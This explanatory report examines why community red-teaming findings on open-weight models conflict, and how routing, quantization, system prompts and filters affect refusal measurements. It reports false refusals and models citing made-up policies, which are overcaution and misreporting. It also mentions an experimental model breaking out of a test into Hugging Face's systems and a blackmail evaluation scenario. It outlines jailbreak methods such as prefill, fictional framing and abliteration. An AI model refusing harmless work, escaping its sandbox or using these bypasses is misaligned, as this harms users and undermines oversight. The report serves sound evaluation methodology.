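# Community red-teaming of open-weight AI models: why findings conflict and how to make them reliable

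## What community red-teaming is and how an open model produces a reply

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run. Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. Community red-teaming is done informally by people outside the laboratories, who give a model awkward or forbidden requests, note its replies and tell others about them, usually online. The models discussed here are language models, which read text and write a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

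*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, its structure or how to assess it. One researcher who took part in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used the term for having one language model attack another. Others studied what people do by hand, which is how most community testing is done. One team collected forum discussions, and another participant began studying the subject after seeing Reddit users post conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery.

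### Who tests, and where

Much community red-teaming happens in public. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) describe a rough division of labour between platforms: Reddit users post first findings, Discord groups experiment together in real time, GitHub users collect the prompts that worked, and X users spread them further. They report that attacks often circulate on these platforms weeks or months before appearing in formal security assessments.

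The forum to know for open-weight models is r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community about running models on one's own hardware. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) gathered 52,518 posts made there between March 2023 and January 2025, with comments from 61,408 people. Casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry all post there. In the threads the researchers sampled, the median participant left a single comment, so a tester may be gone by the time someone asks exactly what they ran.

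The same study shows strengths and weaknesses in this kind of work. Members accused one another of picking flattering benchmarks, and when one person measured how compression affected a model, others added their own results. But compressed copies of models often circulated without a standard test comparing them to the originals. One member complained that the same online service gave wildly different outputs for an identical prompt.

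Some testers run a model on their own machine with software called a local runner, such as llama.cpp or Ollama. Others send their requests to a provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware and sells access to them. These requests often go through a router, a service that passes each one to one of several providers. The best known router is OpenRouter, which carries requests to closed commercial models as well as open-weight ones, according to its *State of AI*.

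An endpoint is one provider's running copy of a model, with its own settings, at a given time. Two endpoints with the same model name can behave measurably differently. A tester who wants to stay with one provider can pin the request, which means telling the router to use only that provider.

Volunteer leaderboards and prize contests are two other, more organised kinds of testing. Leaderboards turn many people's judgements into a ranking. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), people compare two replies without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes produce a rating (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). That rating measures general chat quality, so a high rating is poor evidence about what a model will refuse. Prize contests pay people who get a model to misbehave in ways the organiser has specified.

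### How much people use open-weight models

This matters beyond hobbyists because many people rely on these models. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects applications to many models. This was their first majority there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). In the same month, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, by tokens, were open-weight (Mozilla, 2026, *The State of Open Source AI*). In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both, apparently counting only those who use at least one of the two.

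Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in the same week a year earlier. Those totals include closed models but exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and anything people run on their own premises.

They leave out a large amount of usage. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one of the providers, announced it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day to its customers' customized models alone. That is at least 280 trillion a week, more than everything that passed through OpenRouter. The comparison supports Lambert's description of all the available measurements of open-model adoption as "incredibly imprecise".

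Download counts are an even rougher guide. Lambert and Brand counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of the leading open language models by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Automated software inflates the count by downloading the same file repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve it to many people. The breakdown by size is more useful for interpreting test reports. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of downloads, whereas DeepSeek, whose popular models are very large, led in OpenRouter traffic. People testing at home and people testing through a router are therefore often testing different models.

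A company that keeps its weights private can also change its safeguards when it learns of a problem. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, points out that users can modify an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, lists over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). These are copies whose weights someone has altered so that the model no longer refuses requests. The original developer can test the version it released but has no practical way to test every altered, compressed or re-hosted copy.

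Testers look for harmful replies and for false refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request. False refusals can hinder legitimate work. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first used commercial American models to investigate. Hall reports that these models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

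### From weights to reply

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives false refusals, and asks it which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. This is a safety question, but it sounds like a request for instructions for making toxic gas. Several steps lie between the developer's release of the model and the reply the tester sees, and somebody makes a choice at each step.

A tester first chooses a model file. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted more than two million models on Hugging Face, and a popular model appears there in many versions: the developer's own release, compressed copies, copies that others have trained further, and abliterated copies. Their names can be very similar.

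Most people who run a model at home then use a compressed copy. Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits each, to save memory and cost. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) sets out the scheme behind most of the formats in llama.cpp. The file holds a small number for each weight, along with a scaling factor and, in some formats, an offset, and the software rebuilds the weight from them:

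restored weight = scale × stored number + offset

With four bits, the stored number can take only sixteen values, say the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.1 and the offset is zero, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and restored as 0.2. Every weight in the model may shift slightly like this, but the model takes up much less space. In *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026), a model adapted to engineering standards for rivers shrank from 15.3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 4.7 gigabytes, or just under five bits per weight.

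Next, a program has to load the file and do the arithmetic. llama.cpp does this on ordinary computers, and both Ollama and LM Studio, another popular local runner, build on it (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*). By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware, each with its own code. Providers generally use other software, designed to serve many customers at once.

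The model receives a conversation as one continuous run of text, not as the separate boxes the tester sees. A chat template converts the conversation into the exact text format the model was trained on, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the software applies the wrong template, the model still produces a reply, but it is responding to text in a format it wasn't trained on.

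The template usually starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user often doesn't see. It might tell the model to be brief or to decline anything about dangerous chemicals. At the end, the template opens the model's turn and leaves it empty. A tester with enough control over the text can write the first few words of the reply, such as "Certainly, the combinations to avoid are", and let the model continue. This is called prefill, and it can lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have refused.

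Then the model writes. For each next token it computes a score for every candidate, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one. Temperature is the setting for how much chance enters that choice. If z is a candidate's score and T the temperature, the candidate's probability is

p = exp(z / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z / T) over all candidates)

Suppose the model can begin its reply with one of two words, "Sorry", which has a score of 2, or "Never" (as in "Never mix bleach with..."), which has a score of 1. With the same weights and the same question, it opens with "Sorry" about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 97% of the time at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0 the software picks the word with the higher score, so the reply always opens with "Sorry". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the first word can determine whether the rest is a refusal or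 an answer.

Users often don't choose these settings themselves. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes how each model in Ollama comes with a "modelfile" that can set the temperature, the system prompt and top_p, which excludes the least likely candidates from the draw. The models Ollama supplies are also quantized versions of the originals. The river-engineering model's modelfile set the temperature to 0.3 and included a system prompt written for its subject.

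An application or a provider may also add filters, which are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the user, and block disallowed content. A tester who receives a polite refusal often cannot tell from the wording whether the model or a filter produced it. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". Ghosh was talking about AI agents, with their permissions and isolated computing environments, but the remark also applies to a simple chat window.

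The last step is scoring, which means classifying the reply. The scorer may be the tester, a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help", or a judge model, which is a language model used to score another model's replies. When testers try to produce harmful behaviour, they usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of goals, scored as having produced that behaviour. If a tester tries ten times at each of ten goals and succeeds once at each, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by goals.

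### Two testers and "the same model"

The following case is invented. Tester A posts on a forum that a certain open-weight model is useless for safety advice, because it refused the question about household cleaners 9 times in 10. Tester B replies that this is nonsense: B asked "the same model" and got 2 refusals in 10. Both are honest and both counted correctly. Their set-ups could still differ at any of these points:

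- What they were testing. A may have used a chat application with its own system prompt and filter, and B the weights with nothing around them.
- Who answered. If A went through a router without pinning a provider, the ten requests may have gone to several endpoints.
- What the endpoint was running, which could be a quantized copy or another version of the model. In early December 2026 the two most used entries in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017" and "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash", and a forum post about "V4.1 Flash" could mean either.
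- What was on B's own machine: the file (perhaps an abliterated one), its quantization, the chat template and the temperature in the modelfile.
- Chance. Ten replies is a small number when each reply involves a random draw.
- How they asked. One may have worded the question more alarmingly, kept all ten attempts in a single conversation, or used prefill.
- What they counted. A reply that opens with a warning and then lists the combinations might be a refusal to A and an answer to B.

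More than one of these differences may apply at once, and we can't tell which from the two forum posts alone. A and B would also need a fixed point of comparison, such as a reference deployment, which is a fully documented copy of the model that testers compare other copies against. The following sections cover these differences in order, then how to re-run a disputed finding and report it.

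## Deciding what a claim is about: the weights, the endpoint or the application

Tester A wrote that a model is "useless for safety advice", and tester B called that nonsense. Nobody can check one post against the other yet, because neither tester has said whether the claim is about the weights, one provider's endpoint, or an application that adds its own system prompt and perhaps a filter to an endpoint. Even the endpoint and the weights can give different results. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran its own copies of AI models for its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), and 24 of 103 endpoints scored statistically below the company's copy of the same model.

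A can repair the post by writing down what was run and what came back:

> On December 2, a chat app at its default settings left out the dangerous combinations in 9 of 10 new conversations when asked "Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?"

B can do the same:

> The reply to the same question left out the combinations in 2 of 10 new conversations when the developer's weights were run from a 4-bit file in llama.cpp, with no system prompt and at temperature 0.7.

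Both sentences can be true, so the testers no longer disagree. To have a real disagreement, they need a claim that A believes and B doesn't. They might choose "At full precision, with the developer's chat template, no system prompt and temperature 0.7, these weights leave out the combinations more than half the time." A's nine refusals are weak support for this claim, since the app may have caused them. B's result is closer to a test of it, but B ran a compressed file. Either tester could now run the right test, and the other would have to accept the result or find a fault in it.

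Rewriting the claim also narrows its subject. A asked one question about cleaners and drew a conclusion about safety advice in general. To support the broader claim, A would need to ask a list of safety questions, preferably chosen before seeing how the model answers them.

### Five kinds of claim

A forum thread can go from one odd model reply to an accusation against the developer within a few posts. Posters make several different claims along the way, and each needs more evidence than the last.

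| Claim | A's version of it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It happened once | "The app refused my question." | The complete text sent and received, with the date, the service and the model name |
| It happens at a given rate in a stated set-up | "The app refuses this question about 90% of the time." | Repeated runs in new conversations with nothing changed between them, the number of runs, and the rule for counting a refusal |
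| It happens more than in another model | "It refuses this more than model Y does." | The same questions, settings and counting rule for both models, and enough runs to rule out chance |
| The weights cause it | "The model itself is over-cautious." | Runs of the weights without the app's system prompt or filters, and runs of other weights in an otherwise identical set-up |
| The developer intended it | "The company trained it to refuse this." | Training data, internal or published documents, or a statement by the developer |

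One example can disprove a claim that something never happens. If a developer promises that its model won't explain how to make a nerve agent, one authentic transcript of it doing so refutes the promise, no matter how many refusals other people collect. But that transcript is almost no evidence of how often the model fails.

Community testers can meet the standard for a rate without much equipment. The post *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* reports a test of whether that phrase changed how models handled a harmless paraphrasing task. Refusals rose for some of the four models. The tester named the models, used the same 100 items in three runs and kept the generation settings fixed, so a reader who doubts the result knows what to repeat. The post also suggests that cautious public models might be less useful for safety research by default. One task can't establish a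 claim that broad, so "might" is the right word.

The weights take part in every reply, so "the weights cause it" needs a strict definition. Here it means that the behaviour persists when the tester removes the system prompt and filters, and disappears when the tester swaps in different weights and changes nothing else. The tester keeps the developer's documented chat template in place throughout. A tester who has only used an app has not checked either condition.

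Running a model more times cannot establish whether its developer intended it to refuse a topic. The developer may have trained it to refuse, or the refusals may be a side effect of training on something else, and the replies can look the same in both cases.

### Was DeepSeek's R1 censored when people ran it at home?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Users of DeepSeek's app soon found that it avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Some people replied that the app was responsible and that the censorship went away if you ran the model yourself, but others said they had done so and still saw it. The two groups were mostly describing different layers of the system, the app and the model itself.

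There is good evidence that the app has a filter separate from the model. Fortune (2025) described asking about the suppression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang: the app typed out paragraphs about human rights violations, then abruptly replaced them with a stock message suggesting another topic. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* also reports the tool deleting its own answers. This is about as clear a sign of a filter as an outside tester can get, because the model had already written the answer when something else removed it. But the filter doesn't account for everything people saw in the app. *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025) also reports vague answers and state-approved narratives, which a model can produce without any filter.

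TechCrunch's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally* reports a quick check that found clear censorship in a "locally run" version available through Groq. Groq is a provider, so the check tested a hosted endpoint on Groq's hardware, not a model on the tester's own machine. It still shows avoidance outside DeepSeek's own app, where DeepSeek's deleting filter presumably wasn't operating, but it doesn't show what settings or instructions Groq had added.

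For the weights themselves, TechCrunch relays a Wired investigation in which a locally run version produced reasoning that it should "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution and concentrate on the "positive" aspects of the Chinese Communist Party. Human Rights in China relays a similar report from an X user whose local copy repeated propaganda lines. The claim that censorship vanished when the model was run locally is therefore false as a general statement, because at least some copies still avoided topics and slanted their answers even though the deletions had stopped.

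The full R1 was too large for a consumer laptop, so DeepSeek also released distillations, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output. It built these from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Fortune found the censorship "far less consistent" in the small distillations than online. Somebody who posted that "R1" had answered a question about Tiananmen Square on a laptop had very likely tested a distillation, so the result is weak evidence about the full model's weights.

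It also makes the cause harder to identify. Suppose a distillation built on Qwen gives the official line about Taiwan. It may have learned this from R1's output or inherited it from Qwen. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, notes that the later Qwen 3 has built-in opinions about Taiwan's status. A tester could separate the two by asking the original Qwen model and the distillation the same questions, with identical settings and no system prompt. The Llama-based distillation would make a good second check.

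The 2025 reports record instances of avoidance in the app, on a hosted endpoint and on local machines, but not how often they occurred. This is enough to refute the claim that only the app avoids these topics, but not to establish how strongly the full R1 weights avoid a topic. A better test would ask a fixed list of questions many times and pair each with a question about a comparable event in another country, so that a general reluctance to discuss massacres wouldn't be mistaken for political censorship. Systematic comparisons exist for Chinese models as a group. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pan and Xu in which models from China refused politically sensitive Chinese-language questions substantially more often than models from elsewhere.

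It's hard to think DeepSeek didn't intend the censorship in its app, because someone had to build the filter that deletes answers about Xinjiang. Intent is harder to establish for the weights. Li points to the rules Chinese chatbots operate under, which give the company a motive. But a model could also pick up an official line from its training text without anyone choosing that result. The training data would help settle the question, but DeepSeek hasn't released it. Willison argues that, for Chinese open models generally, outsiders can't determine conclusively what a developer has put into the weights without seeing the training data.

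### Was gpt-oss too strict or too weak?

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Many users complained that the models refused far too much. Other people posted jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers it's supposed to withhold, and called the safeguards flimsy. Someone who read both complaints could easily conclude that one side was wrong.

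The complaints are about false refusals, which testers measure with harmless requests, while the jailbreaks are about resistance to attack, which testers measure with harmful requests.

In an invented example, one tester sends a model 100 harmless requests and it refuses 30. Another presents 100 harmful requests as scenes from a novel and gets answers to 60. The model has a false refusal rate of 30% and an attack success rate of 60%, so it's fair to call it both too strict and too weak.

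One weakness, reliance on wording, could produce both results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. According to Weidener and colleagues, the test showed that models refuse plainly safe requests when the wording resembles that of unsafe ones. A model that relies on wording in this way will refuse a harmless question that contains an alarming word, and will tend to answer a harmful one after an attacker has removed the alarming words. Finding out whether gpt-oss behaved like this would require a test with both kinds of prompt.

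Across many models, strictness does seem to make models somewhat safer, but the link is far too loose to infer one quantity from the other. Weidener and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a test with 80,000 prompts, on which the more safety-aligned of 32 models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. On the Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, nine models refuse at least 95% of a set of clearly dangerous biology prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts run from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Subtracting the benign refusal rate from the dangerous one gives a rough measure of how well a model tells the two apart, and on this measure Grok scores at least 0.92 out of 1 and Kimi at most 0.09.

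Those dangerous prompts were plain requests, which are easier to refuse than attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The name HarmBench can refer to tests of either kind. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* gives results for 81 models from a leaderboard that sends each of 400 harmful requests directly, while the original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to its requests. Two people could therefore correctly quote HarmBench figures for the same weights, one reassuring and the other alarming.

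A model may also show a low rate of bad behaviour because it doesn't understand the task, rather than because of its safeguards. In *GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model*, a tester tried to reproduce an experiment in which a model plays an assistant called Alex and has an opportunity to blackmail a man named Kyle. gpt-oss didn't blackmail him, but more than half the time it didn't play Alex either, and continued the email log as the other characters. The tester then showed it the materials, said they came from an alignment evaluation and asked what the assistant was supposed to notice. This control question distinguishes a model that sees the opportunity and declines it from one that never sees it. The tester concluded that gpt-oss didn't understand the task. Without the control question, the same result could have been posted on a forum as evidence of good alignment.

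Findings can also depend on settings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that users can adjust how much reasoning the models do before answering, so two testers of "gpt-oss-120b" may have run it at different levels of effort. A jailbreak that depends on prefill works only in a set-up that allows it. Someone who alters the weights to remove refusals has shown that a person with the file can do this. That is an important finding, but it does not show that a clever prompt can overcome the released model's refusals.

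Some of the complaints mixed several kinds of claim. Techzine, which mostly tested the 20b model, found that Google's Gemma and Mistral Small 3 "almost always" gave output related to the prompt, but said gpt-oss was held back by "OpenAI's reluctance to let it run free". Techzine gave no counts for the comparison between models, and the replies are poor evidence for the claim about OpenAI's motives.

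A Hugging Face discussion titled *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens* shows how this happens. When a user asked for about 40,000 tokens of text, the model's visible reasoning referred to a "policy" on extremely long requests, and the model then offered to write the text in parts. The user concluded that OpenAI had embedded policies to limit the output. But a model generates its reasoning in the same way as its answer, and other users reported gpt-oss citing restrictions that were implausible or seemingly made up. The transcript proves only that the model once generated those words. Attributing the policy to OpenAI would require finding it in something OpenAI wrote. The same caution applies to the "avoid mentioning" line in R1's reasoning.

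### Refusals by the service and refusals by the model

DeepSeek's app revealed its filter by deleting text on screen, but most filters are harder to spot. Many are classifiers, small programs that sort requests into allowed and disallowed. When a classifier flags a request, the provider's software can return a sentence such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" in place of the model's reply. The tester then reports that the model refused the request, although the model never received it.

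A system prompt works differently, because the model itself writes the refusal. It does so in its usual style and often without mentioning any instruction, so the tester can learn even less from the wording. Weidener and colleagues tested 36 biology prompts on five models with four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates for the three non-Anthropic models, including R1, varied by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points depending on the system prompt. A system prompt in A's app could therefore account for the entire 70-point gap between A and B on the question about cleaners, though the effect on cleaning advice may differ in size from the effect on protein design.

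The providers ranked in the same order under all four system prompts. The sample of models is small, but this suggests that a comparison made under equal conditions can still hold after a change of set-up that would make a stated rate wrong.

Anthropic's two models varied by at most 6.7 points when the instructions changed. In the main test, 99.8% of their refusals fell under a single reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the company's high refusal rate more to the access path than to the weights. A filter in front of the model would explain this stability, but so would very firm training, and stability alone can't distinguish the two.

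Direct records of whether the model or the API refused a request are better evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces a safety index that weighs refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones. It treats refusals at the API, the interface through which programs send requests, separately from refusals by the model. The company tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated person could do with each. An open-weight model that scores lower than a closed one may well be easier to misuse in the form people can get it, but the score doesn't show that its weights are less likely to refuse, because a filter may have raised the closed model's score.

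SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives figures for how much a service can contribute to refusals. The BioTIER benchmark contains 398 hazardous biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 benign or borderline ones that it should answer. Researchers tested four closed models in May for the paper that introduced the benchmark, *BioTIER* (2026), and repeated the test on July 2 with identical prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%. All of its refusals in May were "soft", while almost all of those in July were blocks by a classifier at the API. SecureBio took this as a sign of a new or stricter filter, with no change in the model's own behaviour.

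The autumn results moved in the other direction, toward fewer refusals. Between October 29 and November 5, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of benign and borderline prompts to answering 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over roughly a month. SecureBio traced both changes to the number of blocks at the API. A change in the filter, not the model, could therefore have led two people who tested Opus 5.5 a week apart to disagree about whether the model was over-cautious.

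Users of these closed models can't remove the filter to see how the model responds without it. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, which makes the mistake easier to avoid, but only if the tester records the two kinds of refusal separately. Some published figures combine them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam a score of 64.6% on the same hazardous prompts, second among 13 models. It counts explicit blocks by a provider's safety system as refusals, along with empty replies from successful calls. This is reasonable for measuring what a user of each service would receive, but less suitable for comparing the models themselves. An empty reply may also be a software fault.

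A filter can also pass a request to a different model without a visible refusal. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, users insisted that it had become less intelligent. paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking company took a day to discover that the weights were the same and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic later published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share identical weights but have different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its safeguards affected tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

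Before blaming the model, Tester A can look for signs of a filter, such as identical wording in reply to unrelated questions or a refusal that arrives faster than the model normally produces its first word. If A has access to the API, the raw response may also contain an error or a code for why the reply stopped, which a chat window would hide. None of these signs is conclusive. A stronger test is to send the same question to the weights alone, then add the app's system prompt if A can get it, and then add the filter, with repeated runs at each step. If the refusals appear only once the filter is on, A's complaint is about the app.

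## Finding out which provider answered

A tester can add the app's system prompt and then its filter to see which one causes the refusals, but this works only if the same endpoint answers at every step. A router may send requests to different endpoints unless the tester pins them to one. Without pinning, identical requests from two testers, or from one tester on different days, can reach copies of the model that differ in precision, software and maximum reply length.

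### How a router picks a provider

OpenRouter used to choose mainly by price. Any provider with a significant outage in the previous 30 seconds went to the back of the queue. Among the cheapest of the rest, the software made a random draw in which a provider's chance depended on its price:

weight = 1 ÷ price²

Suppose three providers charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so they get about 73%, 18% and 8% of requests. Even a brief outage at the $2 provider would shift its share to the other two, which would then get 90% and 10% of first attempts.

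The current rule, in OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, takes more into account:

1. The software compares what a good response would really cost at each provider. It looks at the price actually charged, the speed, the delay before the first token, how often the provider turns requests away or fails, and whether its tool calls are well formed. (A tool call is a model's request to run a program, such as a web search.)
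2. Providers close to the best share most of the traffic, and those far behind get a little. A provider with far more errors than the others gets none until it recovers.
3. Each request goes to a provider picked at random according to those shares.
4. If the request fails, the software picks again from the providers that are left.
5. Later messages in a conversation stay with the same provider while it still has the earlier text in its cache.

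These measurements come from recent traffic, and the shares can change within minutes. Because of the last step, ten attempts in one conversation will probably reach the same provider, while ten new conversations may reach several.

The tester's own settings also affect which provider answers. Asking for a long maximum reply rules out providers that don't support one. Setting an account to sort by price overrides the default rule, so two people can send the same text under different rules. Requests that include tools go through a separate step called Auto Exacto, which reorders providers by the quality of their tool calls. Someone who compares a model's refusals in chat with its refusals as an agent may therefore be comparing two different groups of providers.

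If a red-teamer gives OpenRouter a list of backup models, it switches to the next model when the first is down or overloaded, or when moderation flags the request. Moderation is most likely to flag harmful prompts, so a different model may answer the prompts the tester cares about. It's safest to supply no backups and to save the model name returned with each reply.

### A baseline on Monday and a test on Tuesday

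Suppose a tester wants to know whether adding "I work in a hospital" to a medical question reduces false refusals. On Monday the tester sends the questions without the sentence, and on Tuesday with it. Endpoint X refuses 60% of the questions and endpoint Y refuses 20%, with or without the sentence.

On Monday 85% of the requests go to X and 15% to Y, so the overall refusal rate is 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 20% = 54%. On Tuesday X is overloaded and gets only 10%, so the rate falls to 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 20% = 24%. The sentence seems to have cut refusals by 30 percentage points.

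A larger sample makes this mistake look more convincing. With 100 requests a day, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way. With 1,000 it is about 4 points, but the estimate is still centred on an effect that doesn't exist. More requests average out the luck of individual draws but not a change in the providers' shares, because that affects nearly all of Tuesday's requests and none of Monday's.

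The refusal rates here are invented, but the providers' shares of replies come from a researcher's logs for the model QwQ-32B, relayed in a July 2026 post on an AI safety forum. With the same configuration, one run got 90 replies from Nebius and 10 from DeepInfra, and another got 15 from Nebius and 85 from DeepInfra.

The tester could send both versions of the question in random order during the same session, each in a new conversation. Any change in routing would then affect both versions about equally. This makes the comparison more reliable, but the refusal rate would still depend on the mix of endpoints that day.

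### How much the endpoints differ

In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested the usual advice to social scientists to use an open-weight model and set the temperature to zero. They had eight models classify the ideology of sentences from British manifestos, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter, which routed the requests to 33 hosting providers. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, and collected about one million classifications in all.

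Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label all 100 times. This is a demanding standard, since one odd label is enough to fail it. If every sentence had a 1% chance of an odd label on each attempt, only about 37% would pass. The overall rate can therefore be fairly stable even when this figure is low. A low figure is a bigger problem for someone who posts a single reply and expects others to get the same one.

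For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within providers, with the same company giving different labels to the same sentence. Pinning a provider would therefore have removed less than half of the variation for those models. On the researchers' own hardware, the task was perfectly reproducible at temperature zero.

A smaller comparison shows that changing the serving route can change a finding. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) sent the same prompts to gpt-oss-120b over two routes at temperature zero, asking it to judge whether evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or was conflicting. The verdicts matched in 217 of 279 cases. When the evidence was conflicting, the model wrongly picked a side 48% of the time on one route and 39% on the other.

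The confidence intervals for those two rates overlap, so the study doesn't claim that the rates differ. But both routes judged the same cases, so the changed verdicts can be counted directly. Twenty-eight changed from picking a side to "conflicting", and only five changed the other way. If the routes were interchangeable, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but the study covers only one model and two routes, so it isn't good evidence of how large the problem usually is.

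Neither study shows which endpoint is faulty. To find out, testers need questions with known answers or a reference deployment. In August 2025, soon after the release of gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis ran a set of competition mathematics problems on the model 32 times at each provider, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores of 93.3% at six providers, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon, 80% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models.

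Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM, a program many providers use to serve models. That version ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at medium effort. By August 20, Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%, but Amazon was at 80%. According to *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), a model's results usually differ widely between providers in its first week and only slightly a month later, as providers fix their software. Reports about a new model are therefore likely to conflict in its first days, when the most people are posting about it.

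Some gaps remained when Artificial Analysis launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026. Some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old, scored 22% on a test of tool calls, against 37% for the company's reference deployment. For GLM-5.2, limits on output length cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning, and the endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the reference score or less on hard science questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

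The index covers tool calls, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives each test a third of the weight:

index = 100 × the average of (endpoint's score ÷ reference's score) over the three tests

An endpoint that scores 22% on tool calls, against 37% for the reference, has a ratio of 59%. If it matches the reference on the other two tests, its index is still about 86, so the separate scores are worth checking. The company repeats each test 3 to 25 times and marks an endpoint as different only if the 95% confidence interval excludes the reference score. By chance alone, about 2 or 3 of the 103 endpoints would fall significantly below the reference, but 24 did.

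None of the three tests measures refusals, so an endpoint can match the reference on science questions and still have a filter that blocks questions about cleaning products. But the faults the index detects can still distort red-teaming. For example, if an output limit stops a model halfway through its reasoning, the tester gets an empty reply, which a poorly designed scoring rule may count as a refusal.

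Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose replacing the model's name with a fuller description of what a user is calling:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model variant, p the provider, π the request formats and features the endpoint supports, W the amount of text it can handle, C its price, L its speed, R its reliability and t the time of measurement. A forum post that gives only the model's name specifies v at most. On a router, price and speed can affect what is refused because they help determine which endpoint writes the reply.

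The data come from AI Ping, which routes requests between providers and employs the researchers. In the last quarter of 2025 it listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices tended to stay close to the developer's own, while speed, text limits, supported formats and error messages varied more. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the providers' replies were equally good. Nor did they check whether each endpoint ran the exact weights it named, which takes a statistical test. They estimated that routing made Qwen3-32B 37.8% cheaper than going directly to the developer, which gives ordinary users a strong reason not to pin a provider.

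### Why one provider's replies vary at temperature zero

Hosted endpoints often give different replies to the same request even at temperature zero, where chance plays no part in the choice of token. The replies differ because the tokens' scores change slightly between requests.

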